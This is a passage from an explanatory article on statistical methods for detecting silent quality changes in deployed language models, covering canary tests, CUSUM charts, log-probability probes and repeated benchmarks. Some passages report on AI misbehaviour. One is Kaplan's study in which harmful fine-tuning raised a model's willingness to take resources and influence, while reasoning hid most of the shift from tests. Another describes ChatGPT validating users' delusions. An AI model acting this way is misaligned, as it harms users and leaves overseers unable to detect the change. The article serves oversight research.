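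Kübler and colleagues tried this on real models. When they stored part of Llama 3.1 8B's working memory in 8 bits and did the related arithmetic at that precision, its score fell by 0.79 points over about 25,000 tasks. A drop that large would occur by chance in only about 2 of 100,000 comparisons. They also report detecting a drop of 0.3 points in a larger model, but the evidence for it is marginal. The lowest p-value from their three tests was 0.025, and they flagged a decline if any test fell below 0.05, a rule that could produce false alarms up to 15 percent of the time.

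In their reruns, repeating the same command on the same model flipped 1.3 percent of the scores, and changing the hardware or serving software flipped up to 2.8 percent, with no significant loss of accuracy. The direction of the flips therefore matters more than their number. Tasks that never flip take computing time without adding evidence. Kübler and colleagues dropped nearly half of a 12,000-question benchmark and still kept 1,662 of the 1,864 flips that the 8-bit change had caused. A team watching for accidents might still want to keep some of the tasks that the model always passes, since a severe fault could make it fail those too.

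Asking each question several times also helps, because averaging the answers reduces prediction noise. In one of Miller's worked examples, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable gap on a 198-question test from 13.2 to about 7.5 points. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that pairing and averaging together reduce the gap needed for significance from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

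### A fault in a small share of the traffic

Live traffic offers far larger samples than any benchmark, but a fault may touch very little of it. Suppose that a fault reaches 0.8 percent of requests, the initial share in a real routing fault at Anthropic, and that users complain about 1 percent of sound answers and 2 percent of faulty ones. The complaint rates are invented. Complaints are user reports rather than passive telemetry, but the arithmetic is the same for any yes-or-no signal in the logs, such as whether a user repeats a request. The overall complaint rate becomes

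0.992 × 1% + 0.008 × 2% = 1.008%

With δ = 0.00008 and V = 0.0199, the sample-size formula gives about 24 million requests before the fault and another 24 million after it. If the operator instead compares the faulty group of servers with a sound group, the rates are 2 percent and 1 percent, so δ = 0.01 and V = 0.0295, and about 2,300 requests from each group are enough.

The difference is so large because mixing the faulty requests with all the others shrinks δ by a factor of 125, and the required sample grows with the square of that factor. The advantage is smaller in practice because the faulty group receives only one request in 125, so the service has to handle about 290,000 requests before 2,300 reach that group. At a million requests a day, this takes seven hours, compared with 24 days for the overall rate.

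If a benchmark sent 1,000 tasks through the same public service, about eight would reach the faulty servers. If the fault lowers the success rate from 80 to 60 percent (also invented figures), the model would fail only one or two more tasks, far less than the score varies by chance. But splitting results by server group helps a benchmark as much as it helps telemetry, and a provider that can send test tasks to each group needs very few of them to detect the fault.

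| Comparison (invented figures) | Change in the measured rate | Sample needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints in all traffic, before and after | 1% to 1.008% | 24 million requests |
| Complaints, faulty servers and sound ones | 1% against 2% | 2,300 requests |
| Benchmark through the public service, before and after | 80% to 79.84% | 980,000 tasks |
| Benchmark sent to each group of servers | 80% against 60% | 80 tasks |

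Telemetry has the advantage of coming from every group all the time, whereas a benchmark covers only the groups that somebody thought to test.

Software companies already split traffic in this way when they release new versions. They send a small share of users to the new version, called the canary, and compare it with the old one. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a new version fails on 20 percent of requests but receives only 5 percent of the traffic. The overall error rate is therefore 1 percent, which might seem normal, but graphing the two versions separately makes the fault obvious. ACM Queue's *canary analysis* (2018) describes a Google service that automates this comparison, and recommends defining the canary group as finely as possible, down to the individual process.

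Comparing two groups at the same time also rules out many false explanations. Google warns that comparing a service before and after a change is risky because time is one of the largest sources of variation. If a release goes out on Monday, for instance, the comparison is partly between weekend users and weekday users. In the complaint example, the overall rate would rise by the same 0.008 points if more demanding users, who complain about 2 percent of sound answers, replaced ordinary users in 0.8 percent of the traffic. With 24 million requests, an operator could detect the rise but could not tell whether a worse model or a change in users had caused it without correcting for the usage mix.

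The two groups have to be comparable, though. If the faulty servers handle only very long documents, their users may have complained more even before the fault. If a change reaches every server at once, there is no unaffected group to compare with. Google therefore advises teams to check absolute targets as well as the difference between groups.

Requests from the same person also tend to resemble each other, so 2,300 requests from 100 people carry less information than 2,300 requests from different people. Miller found a similar effect in DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error tripled after accounting for questions that share a passage. If grouping by person had the same effect on usage data, the required sample would be about nine times as large.

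### Watching all the time

Each daily check of a live signal is another chance for a false alarm. If the model has not declined, a test with a 5 percent false alarm rate, run on 30 independent days, has a 79 percent chance of raising at least one. The usual remedy is a stricter threshold, which makes real declines harder to detect.

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, calculated how repeated checks affect the size of the fall in accuracy that a monitor can reliably detect. The monitor follows a model through a 100-turn conversation, averaging its latest 20 answers. If the model starts at 80 percent accuracy, a single check with a 5 percent false alarm rate can reliably detect a fall of about 24 points. Spreading that false alarm rate over 67 checks raises the detectable fall to 38 points. Combining 18 conversations at each turn lowers it to 9 points.

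Stricter thresholds delay detection especially when the monitor judges each day's results separately. With a 5 percent chance of a false alarm per month, the hypothetical tracker with 50 new tasks a day would take more than three months, on average, to detect a fall from 58 to 54 percent. A single monthly test with 1,500 tasks and the same false alarm rate would take about 17 days. Both collect the same amount of data, but the daily tracker doesn't combine results from different days.

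A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps that evidence. Each day it adds the shortfall below the normal score, minus a small allowance, to a running sum. If the sum drops below zero, it goes back to zero, and if it passes a limit, the chart raises an alarm. In symbols,

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + m − xₜ − k)

where Sₜ is the sum on day t, xₜ is that day's score, m is the normal average and k is the allowance, usually half the decline that the team wants to detect.

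In a hypothetical run of the tracker that reuses its 50 tasks, the normal average is 58, the standard deviation is 4 (rounded from 4.2), the allowance is 2 and the limit is 20. A 4-point decline begins on day 4.

| Day | Score | 58 − score − 2 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | −4 | 0 |
| 2 | 54 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 60 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 54 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 50 | 6 | 8 |
| 6 | 56 | 0 | 8 |
| 7 | 52 | 4 | 12 |
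| 8 | 58 | −2 | 10 |
| 9 | 50 | 6 | 16 |
| 10 | 54 | 2 | 18 |
| 11 | 52 | 4 | 22 (alarm) |

The CUSUM raises an alarm on the eighth day of the decline, although no single score is more than two standard deviations below normal. According to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a CUSUM with these settings that watches for shifts in both directions takes about 10 observations on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation. A chart that reacts only to single values more than three standard deviations from normal takes 44. The CUSUM also gives fewer false alarms, on average one in every 465 observations instead of one in 370.

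Less noise also shortens the delay. Using new tasks every day adds noise, so a 4-point decline would be little more than half a standard deviation, and the chapter lists 38 observations to detect a shift of half a standard deviation. The simpler chart detects very large shifts slightly sooner, so factories often use both. They may also start the sum at half the limit after restarting a machine, which cuts the delay from 10 observations to about 6 with only slightly more false alarms. An AI company could do the same after each release.

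If the distributions before and after a change are known, no method with the same false alarm rate has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022, *E-detectors*). These distributions are rarely known in live traffic, where usage rises and falls with the working day and one user may send a hundred related requests. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, adds that each answer affects what the user asks next, so observations from a stream of conversations are not independent. Xie recommends anytime-valid methods, whose error guarantees hold however often someone checks the results and whenever they decide to stop, but the article is a position paper and does not test these methods on a deployed model.

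These methods can be understood as a bet. Suppose the normal complaint rate is 1 percent and a gambler with one dollar bets that it has risen to 2 percent. Each complaint doubles the money (0.02/0.01), and each request without a complaint multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, a loss of about 1 percent. If the rate is still 1 percent, the bet is fair, because 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning one dollar into 20 is at most 1 in 20, so a team that raises an alarm at 20 dollars can check the total after every request and keep its false alarm rate at or below 5 percent. If the rate is 2 percent, the money reaches 20 dollars after roughly 850 requests on average.

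With a single bet, the gambler loses practically all the money during a long healthy period. After 10,000 sound requests, it would take a very long time to win back enough for an alarm. In its classical form, CUSUM avoids this by topping the money up to one dollar whenever it falls below that. The e-detectors of Shin and colleagues can instead start a new one-dollar bet at every request and add up all the winnings. While nothing has changed, the expected total can't exceed the number of dollars staked so far. With the alarm set at 1,000 dollars, the first false alarm therefore comes, on average, no sooner than the 1,000th request.

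This guarantee requires only a statement of what counts as normal, such as a complaint rate of at most 1 percent regardless of earlier observations. The observations need not be independent or follow a known distribution. Shin and colleagues demonstrate their detector on the scoring margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, where it signaled an improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned. Their guarantees about detection speed need stronger assumptions than the false-alarm guarantee.

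Netflix has used tests of this kind to let engineers watch a canary release continuously and stop it early if it is bad, with strict control of false alarms, according to *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022). *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) reports that adjusting for other measured factors made a streaming company's canary tests even faster. These tests tracked measures such as the delay before a video plays, where an increase is clearly worse, but it is often unclear whether a change in a language model's text makes it worse.

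All these methods compare new data with a baseline, and the choice of baseline affects whether they detect a decline. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) distinguishes a fixed baseline, taken from an initial period, from one that moves with recent data. A moving baseline adjusts for ordinary growth and seasonal change, but if a system gets a little worse each week, the baseline can fall with it and the decline may never set off an alarm.

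### Searching many groups

An operator seldom knows in advance which servers are faulty, so it has to search for them. In the invented example, the operator might split the servers into 125 groups, each handling 0.8 percent of the requests. Testing each group at a 5 percent false alarm rate would produce about six false alarms per round even if every server worked properly.

The simplest correction divides the 5 percent significance threshold by the number of groups. In the sample-size formula, 1.96 becomes 3.54, and each comparison needs about 5,700 requests instead of 2,300. At a million requests a day, the search takes 17 hours instead of seven, still far less than the 24 days needed without splitting requests into groups. The search gets harder when the fault depends on a combination of causes. Ten properties of a request with five possible values each make 50 groups but 1,125 pairs of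 values, and many of those pairs have little traffic.

Less strict corrections control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The software library *evalci* (2026) offers a strict and a less strict correction for benchmark comparisons, and applies the chosen one to every comparison so that nobody can report only the most striking result. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a survey, notes that when false discovery control is used for continuous monitoring, the threshold rises over time, so a late change can take a long time to detect.

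Combining all the results into one score avoids having to search through them but can hide a decline. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained models on subtly harmful advice and tested seven kinds of misbehavior. In a preliminary run, the overall score did not change, although two of the seven showed clear shifts. Picking the two most striking results out of seven makes false alarms more likely, so Kaplan wrote new questions for both and reported only the results from those. An operator can likewise use one day's traffic to find a group that may have declined and the next day's to test it.

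### When the signal does not follow quality

The calculations for live traffic assume that users complain noticeably more when answers get worse. If the fault raised the complaint rate only from 1 to 1.1 percent, the operator would need about 163,000 requests from each group to detect it. At a million requests a day, the faulty servers would take 20 days to receive that many, even if the operator sorted every request into the correct group.

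A model that has got worse seldom returns error codes, so Bajaj recommends also tracking measures such as the length of answers and their similarity to earlier ones. These measures may not follow quality either. In Şenol's long conversations, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61 to 8 percent, while the similarity in wording between repeated replies to the same question rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A monitor that treated similar wording as a sign of health would have shown a slight improvement, and more traffic would have made that result more precise without correcting it. Agreement among the final answers fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but slowly and mostly after the accuracy had gone. Other declines may look different, because the models were small and the loss of accuracy came from the growing conversation rather than from a silent update.

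The volume of live traffic gives usage data an advantage over scheduled benchmarks only if the signal tracks quality and the operator can separate the traffic by possible cause. Usually only the provider can separate it, because customers rarely know which servers handled their requests. It is easier to test whether a signal tracks quality, because anyone with an open model can deliberately make it worse and see how the signal changes.

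## Experiments with deliberately altered models

Researchers who deliberately alter a model know what they changed and when, so they can count a monitor's misses as well as its false alarms. They can also gradually reduce the size of the change until the monitor no longer detects it.

### A probe of one letter

Chauvin and colleagues tested their one-letter probe in this way before using it on live services. The probe records the log probabilities that some services return with the first token of a reply. A model assigns every token a probability of coming next, and the log probability is the natural logarithm of that probability. A token with a 50 percent chance has a log probability of −0.69, and one with a 1 percent chance has −4.61. Halving either probability lowers its logarithm by the same 0.69, so the scale reveals shifts in unlikely tokens that would hardly ever show up in the text.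 Services that offer log probabilities return them for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

Because these values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, Chauvin and colleagues compare averages. They take ten replies from before a possible change and ten from after it, and compute

S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where n is the number of different tokens in the replies, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i before and after. If a reply lacks one of the tokens, they fill the gap with the lowest value in that reply.

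A permutation test then estimates how often chance alone would produce an S this large. It randomly splits the twenty replies into two new groups of ten, recomputes S, and repeats this many times. If nothing has changed, the real division into before and after is one of 184,756 possible divisions and should look like the rest. If only 1 percent of the random divisions give an S at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.01. The test doesn't require the noise to follow a particular distribution, but it assumes that all replies from an unchanged service are interchangeable, and a daily cycle in server load could violate that assumption.

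To find out how small a change the probe can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a recipe for making 58 altered versions of any open model. Twenty versions are trained further on 1 to 512 real chat conversations. Half of these use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Another 22 versions have weights removed, from one in 1,024 to all of them, and the last 16 have random noise added to every weight. The team applied the recipe to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, producing 290 altered models.

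| Method | What it sends | AUC (95% interval) | Yearly cost of hourly requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | The letter "x", for one token back | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| Benchmark subset | 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Comparison of sampled text | 25 prompts, for 50 tokens each | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The probe clearly cost less than the benchmark, but its lead in AUC is uncertain because the two methods' intervals overlap. The probe was also much better at detecting missing weights. It reached an AUC of 0.9 when one weight in 1,024 was missing, while the benchmark needed one in 16 to be missing and the text comparison needed half. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which changes a model far less than ordinary training does.

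The 14 cents a year pays for one request an hour. A test needs ten new replies, so collecting them takes ten hours at that rate. Sending ten requests every hour would still cost only about $1.40 a year.

Chauvin and colleagues also scored the benchmark in this comparison in an unusual way. They added up the change in accuracy on each question regardless of direction, so a newly right answer counted as much as a newly wrong one. TinyChange measures the size of its alterations by training steps, noise and missing weights, not by lost accuracy. The AUCs therefore measure how well each method detects any change, harmful or not, and some of the smallest alterations may have done no harm.

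On the 189 live endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues used a much stricter rule. Every hour they compared the latest 24 replies with the 24 before them. Besides the twelve-standard-deviation rule, they required S to exceed 1.0, meaning that the tokens' probabilities had changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The laboratory results for tiny changes do not apply to this version of the monitor, which probably missed many such changes.

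Of the 37 suspected changes, which occurred on 29 endpoints, 34 affected open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model, but a company that hosts it can still change how it runs. Part of the imbalance arises because the team spent more time monitoring open-weight models. If all the endpoints at OpenAI, xAI and Azure were closed models, closed models made up about a quarter of the monitoring time. Even then, open-weight endpoints had suspected changes roughly once a year each, about four times the rate for closed ones. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes.

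The team had asked four providers about earlier suspicions, and none confirmed a particular change, though Nebius said that it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 looks harmless. On a Chutes endpoint, the tokens attached to the probabilities changed but the probabilities did not, which suggests a relabeling in the software that turns numbers into text.

The probe can also miss a real decline. A provider that shortens long answers at busy times may leave the first token unchanged, and a fault that affects only long documents would not affect a one-letter request. Most services also do not return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many providers, 164 of the 710 working endpoints returned them.

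### Prompts on which two answers tie

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, by a team that includes Chauvin, describes a method for services that return only text. It depends on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. The model divides each token's score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. If only two tokens are in the running and their scores differ by d, the leader's probability at temperature T is

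p = 1/(1 + e^(−d/T))

If two tokens have equal logits and an update puts one ahead by 0.02, that token's share at a temperature of 1 rises from 50 to 50.5 percent. By the sample-size formula for comparing two periods, a monitor would need about 157,000 requests per period to detect that change. At a temperature of 0.01, the share rises from 50 to 88 percent, and about 20 requests per period are enough. If the logits start well apart, a low temperature makes the update harder to detect, because the model picks the leading token every time both before and after it.

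The method therefore searches for prompts that produce ties. Rounding and noise in computer arithmetic create exact ties that in theory should almost never happen, and tests found at least one such prompt on 78 percent of 131 live endpoints. The method sends each candidate prompt three times at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then samples five of these prompts 50 times each as a baseline, and each later check sends each prompt three times. A single prompt would give too many false alarms, since an unchanged two-way tie gives the same answer all three times in a quarter of checks, but all five prompts do so together in only about one check in a thousand.

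On an enlarged version of TinyChange with nine models, this method reached an AUC of 0.90, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best alternative that also uses only text output reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. Even for models altered by a single step of extra training, this method's AUC was 0.87.

In a field run, the team checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. They counted a change only if the new pattern held for at least four days, so each one took about four days to confirm. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of the eight. The company had begun sending requests for an older 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-parameter one, so this change may well have been an improvement.

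A change may remove the old ties, and the monitor may then have to find new ones. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a system that avoids this search by sending every endpoint the same fixed set of ordinary prompts.

### How much worse a changed model is

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, tested whether a large change in a model's probabilities indicates a large loss of quality. The study reduced the precision of the weights in two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, then rated their answers to 220 prompts on a scale from 1 to 7.

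Kaplan also ran the unmodified model twice on every prompt as a null test. Two samples from the same model differ only by chance, so the average difference between their ratings should be zero even if the judge is biased. For Qwen it was −0.05, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.08. The spread of the differences shows how noisy the measurement is, and most of that noise came from the model rather than the judge. Unmodified Qwen solved 19 of 27 math problems in the first run and 15 in the second, so someone comparing those two runs might have reported a decline even though the model had not changed.

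Storing the weights in 4 bits did not measurably lower either model's ratings. At 3 bits, Qwen's ratings fell by 0.70 points and Llama's by 1.84. The size of these drops had little to do with how much the probabilities had changed. The 3-bit Qwen's next-token predictions differed from the original's more on English prose than on hard math and programming problems, yet its ratings fell by only 0.46 points on prose, compared with 1.11 on the hard problems. Changing a digit usually makes a calculation wrong, whereas an essay is usually just as good with a different word. In an earlier experiment of Kaplan's, replacing a digit with a plausible alternative changed the judged outcome 23 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a punctuation mark.

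Across individual answers, the rank correlation between the size of the shift and the loss of quality was 0.19 for Qwen and 0.25 for Llama, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The quarter of answers with the smallest shifts lost less quality than the rest, but among the rest the size of the shift made almost no difference. The experiments covered only small models and one way of making them worse. Still, the result gives providers good reason not to treat the strength of a probe's alarm as a measure of harm. Chauvin and colleagues propose using their probe to trigger more thorough tests, and a coding benchmark could be one of these.

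### A shift that reasoning hid

Kaplan later adapted the same instrument to measure disposition, meaning a model's tendencies, such as whether it accepts being stopped or helps with dangerous requests. Disposition is distinct from capability, since a model can become more willing to do harm without losing any skill. Kaplan did not run the part of the test battery that would have measured task quality.

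In the study, versions of Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason in writing before it answers, received extra training on 6,000 medical questions. The share of subtly harmful answers in the training set ranged from none to all. Kaplan compared each version with the one trained only on correct answers, to separate the effect of the harmful content from the effect of extra training. One test used 30 questions, each in six wordings, to measure how often the model turned down money, access or influence that its task did not require.

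The null test here covered 40 combinations of model and settings. The interval excluded zero in two of them, the number expected by chance. With reasoning on, the battery could reliably detect a shift of about 3 percentage points. With reasoning off, the answers varied more and the smallest detectable shift was 6.5 to 8 points.

| Harmful share of the training set | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
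|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift with reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Shift with reasoning off (points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

At a dose of 75 percent, a test with reasoning on found no significant change. Kaplan reports that any shift was probably within 3 points of zero in either direction, which shows how large a change the test could have missed. This bound applies only with reasoning on. With reasoning off, the same weights gave the acceptable answer 30 points less often. Even a little reasoning hid most of the shift in a separate run, where about 256 tokens reduced it from 21 points to 5. The training may have mainly changed how the model answers directly, because the training examples contained no reasoning.

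The null test and the bounds can also be used to measure capability, since Kaplan first used them to measure the quality of answers. Known doses can be used too, if someone can make a model worse by degrees. We don't yet know whether reasoning can also hide a loss of skill. Until someone tests this, a team that monitors a reasoning model would do well to run its benchmarks at every reasoning setting available to users, because a later cut in the default setting could expose a weakness that earlier tests missed.

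Kaplan also found that the unmodified model's readings varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. A monitor that compares Monday's score with Friday's could wrongly flag a difference of that size as drift. The study used two small open models and did not test any real provider updates, so the size of these effects in commercial systems is unknown.

### Planted declines and everyday signals

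All these experiments tested models on set questions, and none recorded how people used them. Kaplan's disposition study counted how often the model used up its token allowance without giving an answer, the one measure in the study that a provider could take from its own logs. The unmodified Qwen almost never ran out. After training on correct advice, it ran out at least once on 30 percent of the test questions, and after training on harmful advice, on 40 percent. A provider could have noticed the retraining without grading any answers, but most of the increase also occurred after training on correct advice.

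Şenol came closer to testing early warning, but used scripted conversations and unaltered models whose tasks became harder or easier at set points. In one part of the study, software gave the model a correct summary of the task at every turn, so its accuracy changed mainly with the difficulty. A CUSUM on accuracy detected the change in 13 to 15 of 18 conversations, depending on the model. A CUSUM on the logical coherence of the replies, which needs no answer key, detected it in 5 to 8. Both raised an alarm in 14 conversations, and the coherence alarm came first in four of them. Şenol added this analysis after seeing the main results, so the exact counts deserve less weight than the general pattern that coherence gave a weaker and usually later signal.

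No published experiment appears to have deliberately made a language model worse for some of its users and then compared the signals in their behavior with a scheduled benchmark. That comparison is needed to determine which gives the earlier warning.

The nearest precedent is a web search experiment reported in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013). For 47 days in early 2011, half of 2.2 million users of a commercial search engine, chosen at random, received results from an older and worse ranking program. On the first day, these users typed 2.5 percent more distinct queries per session than the others (3.66 against 3.57), a difference far larger than chance would explain. The share of their searches that ended in a click and at least 30 seconds on the page also fell immediately.

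Sessions per user, by contrast, rose for the first three days, apparently because people had to search more to find the same things. The later fall became statistically significant only after almost two weeks. An engineer who tracked only sessions would at first have mistaken the worse program for an improvement.

The users also adapted. Song and colleagues followed about 5,000 people in each group whose first badly affected search came after the third week. Those with the worse ranking typed more queries than the control group for about a week, and then fewer. The share of easier searches, such as the name of a site they already knew, rose from about 40 percent to as much as 64 percent. Their click rate dropped at first but then recovered to roughly the control group's level, although the ranking was as bad as before. If people stop giving a coding assistant hard jobs, its success rate in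 the logs could recover too, so a team that missed the first week of a decline might find little sign of it afterwards.

Song and colleagues could easily see a 2.5 percent difference because they had a control group. Without one, ordinary changes in use could hide a rise that small. The team also chose the old program knowing that it scored worse on a standard measure of relevance, so the experiment did not test whether usage data or benchmarks would detect a decline first.

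In a similar experiment on a language model, a team could give a small random group of users a version quantized to 3 bits and track how often they repeat a request or discard the model's code. The team would run the same benchmark on the original and altered versions every day, set the usage alarm and the benchmark alarm to the same false alarm rate beforehand, and record which went off first. Only a company with very many users could do this, and it would have to give some of them worse answers.

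## Benchmarks repeated on live services

Outsiders can send the same questions to a public service at two different times and compare the scores, though they can't run an experiment that gives half of a company's users a worse model. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) made this comparison in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. Many users had suspected for a couple of months that GPT-4 was getting worse, and the paper seemed to confirm this when it appeared in July 2023.

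### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

OpenAI let developers choose between a March and a June version of each model, so Chen and colleagues compared two labeled versions. They did not observe a silent update as it happened. They sent both versions the same prompts, at a temperature of 0.1 to keep the answers consistent. These are GPT-4's results in the revised paper.

| Task | What counts | March | June |
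|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 numbers, prime or not | Right answer | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| 500 counts of "happy" numbers in a range | Exact count | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| 50 easy programming problems | The reply runs and passes the tests as it stands | 52% | 10% |
| The same problems, with text around the code removed | The code passes the tests | 52% | 70% |
| Medical licensing questions | Right answer | 86.6% | 82.4% |
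| Questions that need several searches | Exact answer | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| 1,506 opinion-survey questions | Gives an opinion | 97.6% | 22.1% |

A number is happy if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For 13, the sum is 1 + 9 = 10, and then 1 + 0 = 1. GPT-3.5's accuracy, by contrast, rose on both mathematics tasks, from 49.6 to 76.2 percent on primes and from 30.6 to 48.2 percent on happy numbers.

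The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied the same month in Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, arguing that the paper had found changes in behavior but no loss of capability. A model gets its capabilities mainly from pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat, while companies regularly adjust its behavior with cheaper fine-tuning. A model may therefore still have a skill that a particular prompt no longer elicits.

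Their point about the programming problems was right. The June version put formatting marks around its code, probably for neat display, and the automatic judge could not run replies containing them. The first version of the paper did not check the code inside the marks. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the fall from 52 to 10 percent became a rise from 52 to 70 percent, though with only 50 problems that rise could still be chance. Formatting could also make a model appear to improve. On the questions that needed several searches, the March version sometimes found the answer but wrote it in a form that the surrounding software could not read.

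The mathematics test in the paper's first version asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime. All of them were, so the right answer was always yes. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version called nearly every number prime and the June version called nearly every number composite. They concluded that neither version could test for primes and that only the usual answer had changed.

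Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites of their own, and a large drop remained. A model that called everything prime would score 50 percent on the enlarged set, but the March version scored 84. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes with no factor below 30, so that the model could not take shortcuts. Chen and colleagues drew at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, of which more than half are even and about 95 percent have a factor below 30. The March version must have recognized at least 68 percent of these composites, even if it got every prime right. It apparently recognized the easy ones, whereas the June version hardly distinguished primes from composites.

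Chen and colleagues added a test on counting happy numbers after the rebuttal, and it gives better evidence that the March version was working out some of its answers. The June version mostly answered that the range held one happy number, and it was right 35 percent of the time. Guessing this way could not have produced the March version's score of 84 percent. The average reply also shrank from about 2,160 characters in March to 10 in June. When the prompt did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, the March version scored 27 percent and the June version 32 percent, so most of the loss seems to have come from the June version not following the instruction to write out its working.

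In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said that slightly different prompts would bring the capability out again. Even if so, a business that kept sending the old prompt got worse answers to the same questions, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that the effect on users can be much the same as if the capability had been lost. The study is good evidence that GPT-4 did some work worse when developers moved from one version to the next without changing their prompts, but poor evidence that it had become less capable overall. James Zou, one of the study's authors, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

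A separate team had the same problem with GPT-3.5. *Evaluating Diverse Large Language Models for Automatic and General Bug Reproduction* (2023) describes a program that asks a model to write tests that reproduce reported software bugs. With ten attempts per bug, the March version reproduced 164 bugs and the June version 72. The June version followed the examples in the prompt less closely, and the program that processed its replies relied on a specific format. The researchers declined to conclude that the model had become worse. Anyone who repeats a benchmark can partly guard against this problem by keeping the raw replies and, after a sudden drop, regrading the old and new ones with the formatting removed.

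### One name, two months apart

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found a much larger change under a single API name. They studied how ChatGPT responds to someone becoming delusional. In each 20-turn conversation, another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user, starting from one of 14 prompts about topics such as vaccine conspiracies or signs hidden in everyday noise. A grader scored harmful behavior, such as treating a delusion as true, and helpful behavior, such as pushing back or suggesting professional help.

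In mid-August 2025, the model behind the name gpt-5-chat-latest showed about ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior. By early October, the model behind that name showed more helpful behavior than harmful. Based on grading by GPT-5, Kirgis and colleagues describe the October gap as the same order of magnitude as the August one. Their human graders also scored helpful behavior higher in October, but by a ratio of only 2.6 to 1 (5.05 to 1.95).

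A change of model is a more likely explanation for the reversal than a difference in set-up. The August figures came from SpiralBench rather than the team's own test, which was based on it, but ChatGPT-4o scored about the same in both months. OpenAI's documentation says that the model name points to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently uses. Software that uses such a name can get a different model overnight, so a team that wants a stable baseline should use a dated version where one exists.

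The reversal was also an improvement, and it concerned the model's tendencies more than its skill. Timing matters more for early warning, and two tests about seven weeks apart can detect a change but can't narrow down when it happened. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), which tracked GPT models' predictions about materials for 18 months, attributes its largest jump to a change of endpoint on November 20, 2024. The typical error shifted by nearly half a unit within a day. A team that had tested only at the beginning and end of those 18 months could not have told that jump from slow drift.

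Kirgis and colleagues also had research assistants paste the same kind of conversation into ChatGPT's website by hand. ChatGPT-4o scored 7.4 for harmful behavior there and 12.7 through the API, although OpenAI presents the two as closely matched. A benchmark run through the API can therefore measure a different product from the one most people use, and it can miss changes to that product. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that in October 2025, Grok 4's endorsement of a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science ranged from 10 to 92 on the website. Two weeks later it had settled between 70 and 75, with no announced change of version. The API average was 24.8 both times, so a daily API test would have shown a stable model.

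### Fifty programming tasks a day

The best-known public attempt to catch such changes is MarginLab's tracker of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. MarginLab built it after Anthropic published an account of several faults in September 2025. Every day the tracker runs Claude Code on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems graded by automated tests. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes MarginLab as saying that it always uses the latest release and has no ties to the companies that make the models. The tasks go through the same command-line program that customers use, so the tracker also covers the agent software and system prompt.

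The tracker's maker put the cost of running it at $100 to $150 a day at API prices, or $2 to $3 a task, in a post on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. MarginLab instead used a $200-a-month subscription. The maker also wrote that the daily confidence intervals were "quite large and not super useful at the moment", and that weekly results were more sensitive.

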